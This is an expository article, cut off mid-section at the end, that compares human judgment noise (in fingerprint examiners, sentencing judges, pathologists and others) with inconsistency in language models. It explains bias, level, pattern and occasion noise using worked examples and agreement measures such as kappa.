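# Human judgment noise as a baseline for AI inconsistency

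## What judgment noise is and why machine inconsistency is compared with it

Judgment noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Psychologists have studied it mostly in professionals, such as doctors diagnosing patients, judges sentencing offenders and underwriters pricing insurance. Language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply, now do some similar work. Their answers vary too, and critics often give this as a reason not to rely on them. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on how much people's judgments vary and whether they vary in the same way as the models' answers.

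Fingerprint examination is a clear example of human judgment noise, because examiners sometimes reach different decisions about the same images. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decides that the two match, that they come from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the images do not hold enough information to say. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints each, without mentioning that each examiner had judged the same pairs about seven months before. In a random sample of pairs that did come from one finger, the examiners had correctly declared a match 265 times in the first round. In the second round they repeated 236 of those decisions, reached no conclusion in 20 cases, and wrongly excluded the person in 9.

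In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran a comparable test on 25 language models. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rated how well each of 250 summaries held together, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the researchers repeated a request word for word, the two ratings matched 91.6% of the time. When they reworded it, the figure fell to 73.6%. The rewordings were ordinary. For example, in a companion task on facts, one version began "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?" No independent rater confirmed that the paired instructions meant the same thing, so small differences in meaning may explain some of the drop.

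### Noise and bias

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did the most to name and shape the subject. In an interview with Frueh, *Try to Design an Approach to Making a Judgment*, he traced his interest to an experiment at an insurance company, where underwriters' prices for identical cases differed about five times as much as executives had expected. In October 2016 Kahneman, Andrew Rosenfield, Linnea Gandhi and Tom Blaser published *Noise: How to Overcome the High, Hidden Cost of Inconsistent Decision Making* in the Harvard Business Review. According to Shepherd's *Are You Reliable and How Do you Know?*, they argued that professionals often depart from their peers' decisions, their own earlier decisions and their organisation's guidelines. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein extended the argument to medicine, criminal justice and hiring in their 2021 book, *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*.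 Some commentators doubted that the concept was new, and psychologists had measured consistency for decades under other names. The book mainly contributed a common vocabulary and the claim that organisations overlook the problem.

In that vocabulary, a judge is anyone who assesses a case, in a court or elsewhere. Bellibatlu and colleagues also call a language model that assesses a text a judge.

Kahneman and his co-authors explain noise by comparing judgments to shots at a target. Each member of a team fires one shot. If the holes sit close together but well to one side of the bullseye, the team is biased, since bias is the average error of a set of judgments. If the holes scatter widely around the bullseye, with no common direction, the team is noisy. A team is both biased and noisy if its holes scatter widely around a point far from the centre. Bias and noise count in the same way toward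 total error, because the mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the noise, as Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*. The distinction also applies to a single judge. Collins, in a blog post about the 2016 article, compares a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy, which is biased, with one that shows a different weight each time, which is noisy.

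Measuring bias requires knowing the true value, but noise can be measured without it. Let *t* be the true value and *x* a judgment, so that the error is *x* − *t*. Since *t* is the same for every judge, subtracting it shifts all the judgments by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. For example, if three appraisers value a house at £300,000, £340,000 and £400,000, at least one of them is wrong by £50,000 or more, whatever the true price is. The drawback is that judges who all make the same mistake appear perfect on a measure of noise. The consistency score in *JudgeSense* has this property by design, so a model that gives the wrong answer to every item under both wordings gets a perfect score.

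Noise is also a property of a set of judgments, so nobody can tell from a single criminal sentence or diagnosis whether an error came from noise. Variation only counts as noise where somebody has reason not to want it. In an interview with The Conversation, Kahneman gives the examples of criminal sentences and insurance premiums, where an institution is supposed to be consistent. Film reviewers are not expected to agree in this way. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) gives an example from the labelling of emotions in text, where one reader may take "the dog ran towards me" as joy and another as fear without either making an error.

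### How a model comes to give two answers

Asked about artificial intelligence on the radio programme Science Friday, Kahneman said that any algorithm gives the same answer to the same problem twice, and so is free of noise. That is true of a fixed formula such as a credit score, but language models as people usually run them can give different answers to the same problem, for two separate reasons.

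A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. The model uses it to compute a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This random picking is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 84% and 16% at a temperature of 0.5, and at zero the software always picks "yes". Differences between a model's answers to an identical prompt are called run-to-run variation. A temperature of zero should remove it, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which some variation persisted at that setting in commercial services such as ChatGPT.

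The other reason is that two paraphrases of a question pose the same problem to a person but are different inputs to the software, so the probabilities may differ. Wording sensitivity is a change in an answer when the question or instruction changes in form but not in meaning. A model can be very sensitive to wording yet have no run-to-run variation. In the test by Bellibatlu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave identical summary ratings when the prompt was repeated, but changed a third of them when the instruction was reworded. That model would be unreliable for anyone who phrases requests in more than one way, even though Kahneman's description fits it exactly.

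### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

One judge may answer the same case differently later. The fingerprint examiners changed their answers on 11% of their correct matches. Researchers who study people call consistency over time test-retest reliability. The machine counterpart of a judge's inconsistency is run-to-run variation.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different judges reach the same decision about the same case. Judges who are each consistent over time can still disagree with each other. On comparisons they considered easy or moderately difficult, the fingerprint examiners repeated 92% of their own match decisions, while a second examiner reached the same decision 85% of the time. For machines, the counterpart is disagreement between different models given the same prompt.

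A judge may also answer differently when a question is reworded, as survey respondents do. The machine counterpart is wording sensitivity. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 imaginary insurance disputes to 15 models, all released by the end of 2024 (OpenAI's GPT-4 and 14 that anyone can download), and asked in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. All nine versions led to the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. One of the harsher versions asked whether the model disagreed with the statement that the policyholder was *not* covered, which the researchers admit is hard for people too. But even a much milder change, reversing "yes or no" to "no or yes", altered some verdicts.

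Finally, a test taker's total score may change between two supposedly equivalent tests, such as the spring and autumn versions of an exam. Similarly, a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, may change when somebody rewrites or reformats the questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a finding that formatting alone can change accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks.

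A model's answers can change while its overall score stays about the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports a test of four models that answer questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on any model's accuracy, but it changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. The newly correct answers roughly offset the newly wrong ones. Comparing the models by total score would miss this instability, which matters to a patient whose slide is among those with changed answers.

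### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two judgments are the same. In Ulery and colleagues' random sample of same-finger pairs, the first and second decisions matched in 715 of 792 cases (90.3%).

Percentage agreement can flatter. Suppose two doctors each call 10% of scans suspicious and choose them by lot. They will agree on 82% of the scans, mostly because both call nearly everything clear. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above the chance level and divides it by the most that was possible above that level:

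κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two doctors actually agree on 91% of scans, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which sounds much less impressive. The same calculation on the 792 fingerprint decisions gives chance agreement of about 53% and a kappa of about 0.79. For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ulery and colleagues preferred plain percentages for their main results because any correction for chance depends on an assumption about how people would guess.

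Correlation measures how closely two sets of judgments rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It doesn't measure differences in level. If one teacher marks every essay exactly ten points higher than another, their correlation is a perfect 1, even though they never give an essay the same mark. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that two judges rank cases alike, but not that a candidate would get the same result from either.

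The last measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, compares whole distributions of answers. It is useful when a researcher has many answers to each question, either from a crowd of people or from repeated runs of a model. The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If 60 of 100 answers are "yes" under one wording and 40 of 100 under another, the distance is about 0.17. Some studies report its square, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so figures from different papers may not be on the same scale. The measure also doesn't track who gave which answer, so if half of a group says "yes" and half says "no", and everybody then switches, the distance is zero.

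### Whether the criticism is fair

The study of tissue slides criticizes models about as strongly as anyone does. It calls the changed answers disqualifying in the clinic, on the ground that the same case must yield the same diagnosis. Purushothama and colleagues are similarly strict about legal interpretation, holding that any usable model must be robust to how a question is phrased.

The fingerprint examiners did not meet the clinical standard either. They changed 11% of their correct matches without any rewording, which is within the range for the tissue models. The two figures measure different things, since the examiners' changes came after a seven-month delay and the models' came after a change of wording, but it is still reasonable to ask what the models' critics are comparing them with. Li and colleagues ask whether anyone should regard models' sensitivity to changes of instruction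 as a problem if people are just as sensitive.

There are three views on how the inconsistency of models compares with human noise. The first is that critics apply a double standard, because they expect machines to be more consistent than human experts have ever been. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, lends this some support, because it found that people disagree with one another much more than models do. The second is that the inconsistency of models differs in kind from human noise, so the same amount of each would not be equally harmful or equally easy to fix. The third is that nobody can yet say whether people or models vary more, because most studies have tested them on different tasks, with different changes and measures.

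## How judgment error divides into bias, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise

A judge who is always harsher than colleagues and a judge who changes his mind from week to week both add noise, but the remedies differ, so it helps to measure the two separately. Three equations in Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book do this by dividing error into bias and noise, then dividing the noise further. The same arithmetic works for language models, with one extra source of variation.

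### Bias and noise

In an invented example, three loss adjusters, Ann, Ben and Cara, estimate the cost of repairing three flooded houses. Each estimates every house twice, months apart, and has forgotten the first figure by the second time. The builders' final bills are £20,000, £30,000 and £40,000. The table gives the estimates in thousands of pounds.

| | House 1 (bill 20) | House 2 (bill 30) | House 3 (bill 40) | Average |
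|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 21, 23 | 28, 24 | 38, 40 | 29 |
| Ben | 24, 20 | 34, 36 | 49, 47 | 35 |
| Cara | 24, 26 | 39, 37 | 40, 44 | 35 |
| Average | 23 | 33 | 43 | 33 |

The estimates for each house average 3 more than the bill, so the bias is 3. Any single error is the sum of the bias, *b*, and a remainder, *n*, which the book calls the noisy error. Ann's first estimate for house 2 was 2 too low. That error of −2 consists of the bias of +3 and a noisy error of −5. Squaring an error gives

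(*b* + *n*)² = *b*² + 2*bn* + *n*²

Averaging over all the judgments removes the middle term, because the noisy errors average zero by definition. That leaves

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, or the square root of the average squared noisy error. The 18 squared errors in the table average 25. The squared bias contributes 9 and the squared noise 16, so the noise is 4. If the bias had differed between houses, we would square each house's bias and average the squares.

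Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's claim that reducing noise lowers overall error as much as reducing bias by the same amount. This is true if the reductions are measured in squared units. In the original units, the same reduction lowers error more when applied to the larger of the two. Cutting the adjusters' noise from 4 to 3 would lower the mean squared error by 7, while cutting their bias from 3 to 2 would lower it by 5.

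### Level, pattern and occasion

The noise of 4 is the adjusters' system noise, meaning all the variation among judgments of the same case. Part of it is level noise, which arises because some adjusters give higher estimates on average than others. Ann's estimates average 4 below the overall average of 33, and Ben's and Cara's each average 2 above it. The squares of these differences are 16, 4 and 4, which average 8, so level noise is √8, or about 2.8.

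Pattern noise is the disagreement that remains after level differences are removed. In a review for Econlib, Arnold Kling gives the example of two baseball umpires. One calls close fastballs strikes and close curveballs balls, and the other does the opposite. They might call the same number of strikes overall and still disagree on close pitches.

To find the stable part of pattern noise, take an adjuster's average for a house, then subtract the average for that house and the adjuster's level error. Ben's two estimates for house 3 average 48. Subtracting 43 and 2 leaves +3, so he goes higher on that house than his general tendency would predict. The nine results are:

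| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Ben | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Cara | 0 | +3 | −3 |

Their squares average 6, so stable pattern noise is √6, or about 2.4. Occasion noise comes from the distance between each estimate and the same adjuster's average for that house. Ann's figures for house 1 lie 1 either side of 22, and her figures for house 2 lie 2 either side of 26. Over the whole table the squared distances average 2, so occasion noise is about 1.4. The remaining two equations now follow:

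pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise² = 6 + 2 = 8

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² = 8 + 8 = 16

The total matches the 16 calculated directly from the errors. Adding the unsquared components would give 6.7 instead of 4, because errors from different sources partly cancel. For example, Ben's high level raises his estimate for house 1, while his pattern error lowers it.

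The variance (the squared standard deviation) of a sum of two parts is the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which measures how much the parts rise and fall together. In a complete table, where every judge assesses every case equally often, the covariances are zero by construction. The pattern errors in each row and column add up to zero, so those in a judge's row still add up to zero after each is multiplied by that judge's level error.

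An auditor needs substantive assumptions to draw conclusions about other judges, cases and days. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists them for language models, including the assumption that the random effects are independent and average zero. Ordinary court records can easily break this assumption. If the harshest judges hear the gravest cases, it is hard to separate the judges' severity from the gravity of the cases. People who recognise a case also tend to repeat their earlier answer, which makes occasion noise look smaller than it is.

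Using only two sittings also tends to understate occasion noise, because an adjuster's two estimates always lie at least as close to their own average as to the average the adjuster would reach over many sittings. The usual statistical correction would double the squared occasion noise from 2 to 4. Some of what looks like a stable pattern in the table is therefore probably occasion noise.

Dividing error this way shows which remedy would help. Suppose the uncorrected figures held for a large pool of adjusters. Averaging two estimates by the same adjuster would halve only the occasion part of squared system noise, lowering the total from 16 to 15. Averaging single estimates from two different adjusters would halve the total, to 8.

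### The 208 court judges

One of the book's main examples is a survey of American federal court judges. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) had interviewers visit 264 judges in the autumn of 1979, and based the main analysis on 208 of them. Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders, eight bank robbers and eight fraudsters. A card gave seven facts about each offender. One card described a robber aged 18 to 24 who had no criminal record, had followed others' lead in the crime, and had pleaded guilty. The robbery involved less than $1,000, but somebody used a weapon and a victim was seriously hurt. The judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine in any way, and gave the time the offender should actually serve.

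The average prison term in the survey was seven years. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that the sentences two randomly chosen judges gave for the same crime differed by more than 3.5 years on average. Nobody knows the true sentence for a crime, so the survey can measure noise but not bias, and the book does not apply its error equation to judgments of this kind.

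Clancy and colleagues traced 45% of the variance in prison time to differences between the cases and 21% to differences in the court judges' average severity, which is level noise. The remaining 34% came from interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Most of these were between the court judge and the features of the case, which is pattern noise. Dividing the article's sums of squares by the number of sentences converts the shares into years. System noise is about 4.3 years, level noise 2.7 and pattern noise at most 3.4.

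An earlier study, from 1974, found similar patterns using about 20 cases based on real ones. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reports that some judges in the study treated drug traffickers fairly leniently and white-collar offenders harshly, while others did the reverse. In one case, the most and least severe sentences differed by more than 17 years.

Short descriptions may not reflect what happens in court. Clancy and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement might disappear if court judges had more information. Kahneman and his co-authors expect more disagreement in real cases, because those are more complicated. The survey cannot show which view is right, so its figures are best read as evidence that large differences exist, not as estimates of their size in real courtrooms.

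### What a single judgment per case leaves out

Each court judge sentenced each offender only once, so the survey cannot separate stable pattern noise from occasion noise. Suppose a court judge gives a young robber two years more than the judge's usual severity would predict. The judge may always be hard on young robbers, or may have been irritable at that moment, and only a second sentence for the same case would help to tell which. Similarly, the loss adjusters' first estimates alone would give pattern noise of about 2.6, with no way to divide it into stable pattern noise and occasion noise.

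The disparity that Clancy and colleagues measured already includes occasion noise, because each sentence reflects any effect of the moment when the judge chose it. They conclude that the true disparity is probably larger, because they left out instability over time, but repeating the cases would have shown how the total divides without necessarily making it larger. A mood that lasted through the whole interview, which took 90 minutes on average, would count as level noise because it would affect all 16 sentences.

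The survey gives partial evidence about stability, because features such as the type of crime recur across the cases. Interactions between the court judge and six such features account for 22.8% of the variance in prison time. Some of this could be random scatter. Sixteen cases allow 15 independent comparisons, so if the whole 34% were random, each feature would account for about a fifteenth of it, or 2.3%. The type of crime accounts for 11.7% and the offender's record for 4.8%, while the other four features each account for 2.3% or less. Court judges therefore probably held different views about robbery, fraud and past convictions, and kept to them at least for the length of the interview.

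Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, describe an established method for estimating a person's inconsistency without repeated cases. A researcher fits a formula that predicts the person's judgments from the facts of each case. The predictable part is the person's policy, and the remainder is inconsistency, which they equate with occasion noise. In one study of 16 insurance managers assessing job applicants, the correlation between the formula's predictions and each manager's judgments of new cases ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. However, the method counts any consistent habit that the formula misses as inconsistency.

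### Generalizability theory

Educational testing researchers have long used a more general version of this arithmetic called generalizability theory. *Hidden Measurement Error* traces it to work by Cronbach and colleagues in 1972. The theory divides variance among any set of crossed factors. Two factors are crossed if every level of one occurs with every level of the other, as when every adjuster assesses every house.

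*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes students who each write several essays for several raters. Scores may vary by student, task and rater. Each pair of these factors can also interact, as when one rater is especially strict with one student. All three can interact too, but this interaction cannot be separated from leftover error if each rater scores each essay once. That makes seven components, and a fourth crossed factor would make 15.

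The theory also gives a measure of how far scores reflect the thing of interest. In its simplest form, for judgments by *k* randomly chosen judges, this is

reliability = case variance / (case variance + system noise² / *k*)

The average estimates for the three houses, 23, 33 and 43, have a variance of 66.7. A single estimate therefore has a reliability of 66.7 / (66.7 + 16), or 0.81, and the average of three adjusters' estimates has a reliability of 0.93. Reliability depends on the cases as well as the judges, so the same adjusters would have looked less reliable if the houses had needed more similar repairs.

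### The same components in language models

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a notice in the Michigan Law Review, criticises the book for treating algorithms as free of noise. Each component of judgment error has a fairly direct counterpart in language models.

| Component | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Level noise | One judge is harsher on average than another | One model gives higher scores on average than another |
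| Stable pattern noise | A judge is consistently harsh on certain cases | A model consistently scores certain cases higher than other models do |
| Occasion noise | A judge reassesses a case on another day | A model receives an identical prompt again |
| Wording effects | Usually absent, because everyone gets the same question | The prompt changes in form but not in meaning |

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used nearly the same design as the court survey. Seven models scored the text of the same calls for qualities such as sentiment and integrity. Some models scoring higher than others accounted for 33.4% of the variance, and models responding differently to particular calls accounted for 32.2%. About a third came from real differences between the calls, but that share was 74% for sentiment and only 13% for integrity. The court judges' 45% falls between the two, but the tasks are so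 different that the comparison is weak evidence of whether people or models are noisier. The 32.2% has the same limitation as the court judges' 34%, because it combines each model's stable responses to particular calls with leftover variation such as run-to-run differences.

Separating these components requires repeated runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that when researchers run each prompt only once, run-to-run variation gets counted as an effect of the model or the prompt. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects models' accuracy, used one run per version of each question, so it reports its figure for wording sensitivity as an upper limit. Repeated answers are easier to collect from a model than from a court judge, because a model can answer the same question a hundred times without remembering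 its earlier answers.

Wording is an additional factor in studies of models. A noise audit of people normally asks everyone the same question, so it doesn't measure how a different wording would change their answers. In a study of models, a new wording can raise or lower all the scores, affect some models more than others, or change how a particular model ranks the cases. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines the last of these effects, but varies the method of eliciting a model's preferences instead of the wording. It divides the variance specific to a combination of model, method and outcome by the sum of that variance and the model-specific variance that is consistent across methods. If the ratio is close to 1, the ranking is specific to the pairing of model and method, and another method might well produce a different one.

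Wordings are comparable in this way only if they ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires them to keep the same task, scoring rules and answer format, because otherwise a changed answer may be a correct response to a different question. The wording component varies in size between tasks, and *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) found it small compared with the other sources.

Whether differences between models count as noise depends on how an organisation uses them. Differences between court judges are noise because a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge happens to hear the case. If a company sends all its cases to one model, only run-to-run variation and sensitivity to wording are noise in its decisions. The model's level error becomes part of the company's bias, and its stable pattern errors recur whenever similar cases come up. *Hidden Measurement Error* treats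 the choice of model as fixed for this kind of purpose, while *Same Text, Different Numbers* treats its seven models as a sample from a larger population. Treating models as a sample makes sense when the question is whether researchers who happened to pick different models would reach the same result.

### Objections to the equations

Squared error depends only on the size of a mistake, so it treats a prison term that is two years too long and one that is two years too short as equally bad, though many people would not. An organisation can still measure the components of noise without any view about harm, and decide afterwards how much weight to give each kind of error. Random scatter also never reduces the average harm if each further unit of error does at least as much damage as the one before. But noise can help when all that matters is whether an error stays within a limit. Suppose an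 insurer can accept any estimate within 2 of the bill. The adjusters, with their bias of 3, meet that standard in 6 of 18 estimates, but without noise they would never meet it, so reducing noise without correcting the bias would make things worse.

Squaring also gives a few extreme judgments great influence. The book mentions a case in which the court judges' average prison term was 1.1 years but one proposed 15. Outliers like this probably help explain why system noise in the 1981 survey was 4.3 years, while the reported average gap between two court judges was only somewhat more than 3.5 years.

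A more basic objection is that some disagreement is legitimate. Doherty and colleagues argue that stable pattern noise often reflects honest differences in goals, values and training, and that people should examine these differences before trying to remove them. The 1981 survey found evidence of such differences. A majority of the court judges surveyed named the same main purpose for the sentence in only three of the 16 cases. Those who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. In a subsample of 116 judges, such attitudes, political ideology and region together explained about 40% of the variation in average prison terms.

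The equations cannot show whether such variation is unwanted. *Shutting Out Noise* objects that the book avoids this question by putting "unwanted" into the definition. That objection is fair, since what counts as unwanted may differ between court judges, doctors and the annotators who label text for training models. *Shutting Out Noise* also questions why lenient court judges should be the noisy ones when others are average. This misunderstands level noise, which is the spread of the whole group, so severe court judges add to it just as lenient ones do.

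Honest disagreement can still be unacceptable to the people it affects. Doherty and colleagues describe how the US trucking regulator found that fines for identical safety violations varied by region and investigator. The agency treated these differences as reasonable opinions, but also as a problem to solve. Its investigators independently set fines for the same cases, and analysts then showed them how much weight each had given to factors such as culpability and past conduct. After several rounds of discussion and field tests, the investigators agreed on a common formula.

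Simple Justice, a blog on criminal law, objects that consistency comes at the expense of individual assessment. But noise in the book's sense is variation among judgments about the same person on the same facts. Differences between defendants count as case variance, which none of the equations includes in noise. The objection applies more strongly to crude rules, which may reduce noise by ignoring facts that ought to matter.

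The relative sizes of the components are the least certain part of the theory. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein believe that pattern noise usually exceeds level noise, and that its stable part usually exceeds occasion noise. They call this ranking tentative and expect exceptions, such as asylum decisions, where they think level noise dominates. Kahneman told Nesterak that the book was in a way premature, because it came after six or seven years' work on an idea that deserved twenty. In the 1981 survey, pattern noise was larger than level noise for prison terms, but level noise was larger for time under supervision, where the court judge's general tendency accounted for 55% of the variance, interactions for 44% and the case itself for 1%.

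## Experts who judge the same case twice

A researcher can measure an expert's consistency by presenting the same case again after a delay, without mentioning the repeat, and comparing the two answers. If nothing relevant has changed, any difference is occasion noise, which is variation over time in how one person judges the same case. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, add that the expert must have forgotten the first answer and learned nothing significant in the meantime. Ordinary work rarely meets these conditions, so most such studies take place in a laboratory.

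In the paper's own experiment, seven experienced software developers estimated how many hours programming tasks would take them. They attended three half-day sessions about a month apart and made 20 estimates in each. Six tasks came up twice, scattered among 48 that came up once, and the developers could not go back to change an earlier estimate.

Other researchers repeat a case within one session. Ashton (2000) reviewed both kinds of study, including only those in which professionals did a task that resembled their everyday work. He found research in only four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between the areas and between the two designs, so no single figure describes how consistent experts are. The studies also varied so much in method and quality that he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

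### How far experts depart from their earlier judgments

The higher of a developer's two estimates for a task exceeded the lower by 71% on average. One developer estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 the second. Kahneman and colleagues quoted the 71% in their 2016 article, but a few very large gaps pulled up that average, and the median was 50%. The measure also divides the gap by the lower estimate, so a small task that goes from one hour to three counts as a gap of 200%. The same gap would be 100% by the measure Kahneman and his co-authors used for disagreement between colleagues, which divides the gap by the average of the two figures.

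However, small tasks do not explain the result, because the average gap was 93% when both estimates were above eight hours. Adding up each developer's six estimates, as a manager would to price a whole project, reduced the median gap from 50% to 36%, because some of the errors cancelled out. The study is good evidence that large inconsistency occurs, but it had only seven developers, whose average gaps ranged from 38% to 97%, so it does not give a reliable estimate of the usual size.

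Wine judges have also been inconsistent. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Panels of four judges tasted flights of 30 wines that included sets of three samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for identical samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. But matching three scores is harder than matching two, so a judge who gave a wine its usual medal 80% of the time would do so three times in a row only about half the time. The identical samples may also have followed different wines, which could have changed how they tasted.

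Kahneman and his co-authors report a correlation of 0.61 between pathologists' first and second ratings of the severity of the same biopsy results. Collins reads the original article as giving 0.63. If the ratings were about equally spread out on both occasions, the correlation is also the stable share of their variance, so nearly 40% of the variance in a pathologist's ratings was specific to the occasion.

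The fingerprint examiners described earlier were much more consistent. They repeated about 90% of their decisions on prints from the same finger and 86% on prints from different fingers. Ulery and colleagues had made the different-finger pairs difficult by choosing close but wrong matches from searches of an FBI database with prints from more than 58 million people.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

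The examiners' inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of cases. The retest included 389 randomly selected pairs of prints from the same finger. In the first round, examiners had all agreed on whether to declare a match for 257 of these pairs. At the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only 2 of the 257, compared with 44 of the other 132. The unanimous pairs included both obvious matches and prints that everyone found too poor to use. The examiners were almost perfectly consistent on clear cases like these, so the wine judges' inconsistency doesn't show that experts in general are erratic.

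The examiners repeated 69% of their match decisions on comparisons they had rated difficult or very difficult, compared with 92% on the rest.

Ulery and colleagues' explanation is that print quality varies continuously, but examiners have to choose a category. A slight change in how someone reads a faint ridge won't change the category of a clear print, but it can change that of a borderline one. Middle categories are especially unstable because a case can move out of them in either direction. Before comparing two prints, examiners had to say whether the one from the crime scene was good enough to support a match, good enough only to exclude someone, or of no value. They repeated 93% of their judgments in the top category and 85% in the bottom one, but only 55% in the middle. They switched from one extreme to the other in only 18 of 1,403 pairs of decisions.

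Pathologists show the same pattern. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson, Frederick, Pepe and colleagues had pathologists from eight US states read the same 60 breast biopsy slides twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer, but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, meaning abnormal cells classed between harmless tissue and early cancer.

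Experts repeat their earlier answers more often when the categories are coarser. When Ulery and colleagues merged the lower two categories of print quality, consistency rose from 84.6% to 89.7%. Merging categories hides some changes and makes chance agreement more likely, so the increase doesn't mean that the examiners' perceptions became steadier. Much of the contrast between fingerprint examiners and software developers may come from the form of their answers, since an estimate in hours can reflect even a slight change of mind.

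The structure of the task also affects consistency, though the evidence is thinner. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite an experiment in which people were more consistent when they broke a decision into parts than when they judged it as a whole, and a finding that weather forecasters are far more consistent than stockbrokers. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that bank clerks are free of noise because strict rules govern their work, and that chess masters and drivers have little noise because they get quick, clear feedback. They give no repeat-judgment figures for any of these groups.

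### What changes a judgment from one occasion to the next

Kahneman and his co-authors write that irrelevant factors such as mood, the time since the last meal and the weather strongly influence people's judgments. Most research on these factors uses records of real decisions, in which no case appears twice. Researchers have to infer that people judged similar cases differently, and the inference fails if the cases differed in a way the records do not show.

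The best-known example concerns hunger. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on requests from prisoners, most of them for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a meal break the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that making repeated decisions had tired the judges, who then chose the easier option of refusing.

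In a reply the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that the order of the cases was not random. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, usually came last. Danziger and his colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they accounted for legal representation.

Glöckner raised a different problem in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited* (2016). Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. If judges avoid starting a case that looks long when a break is near, the last cases before the break will mostly be short ones, and therefore mostly refusals. In his simulations, this alone made the approval rate fall over the session. He concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect of hunger or tiredness, but he did not claim that there was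 no effect.

The tiredness explanation has also lost support. It drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a limited resource which people use up. When Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues coordinated a test of the theory in 23 laboratories in 2016, with more than 2,000 participants, the average effect was close to zero. Tired experts may still judge differently from rested ones, but the fall from 65% to almost nothing is not a credible measure of the difference.

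There is better evidence that the preceding case affects judgment, though the effect is far smaller than the one claimed for hunger. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant if they had approved the previous one. Loan officers and baseball umpires also tended to alternate. The evidence from umpires is the most convincing, because cameras record where each pitch went, which let the researchers compare calls on nearly identical pitches. The researchers attribute the pattern to people expecting chance to produce fewer streaks than it does, which makes them hesitate to give the same answer several times in a row.

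Evidence on mood is mostly indirect. Grimstad and Jørgensen cite a study by Simonsohn in which the weather affected how much weight reviewers of college applications gave to academic qualities. Mood is one possible reason, but the link with the weather doesn't prove it.

These outside influences probably account for only a small part of occasion noise. The fingerprint examiners worked with images alone, in a test designed to minimise contextual influences, and still changed about a tenth of their decisions. On prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as with another examiner's. When there are only two possible answers, this ratio equals occasion noise's share of squared system noise. Occasion noise was therefore larger than all the stable differences between examiners combined, contrary to the general ranking that Kahneman, Sibony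 and Sunstein tentatively proposed in their book.

### Averaging one person's two guesses

If part of an error comes from the occasion, averaging two judgments by the same person should reduce it. Suppose a person makes *k* independent judgments of a case and averages them. The expected squared error is

bias² + level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise² / *k*

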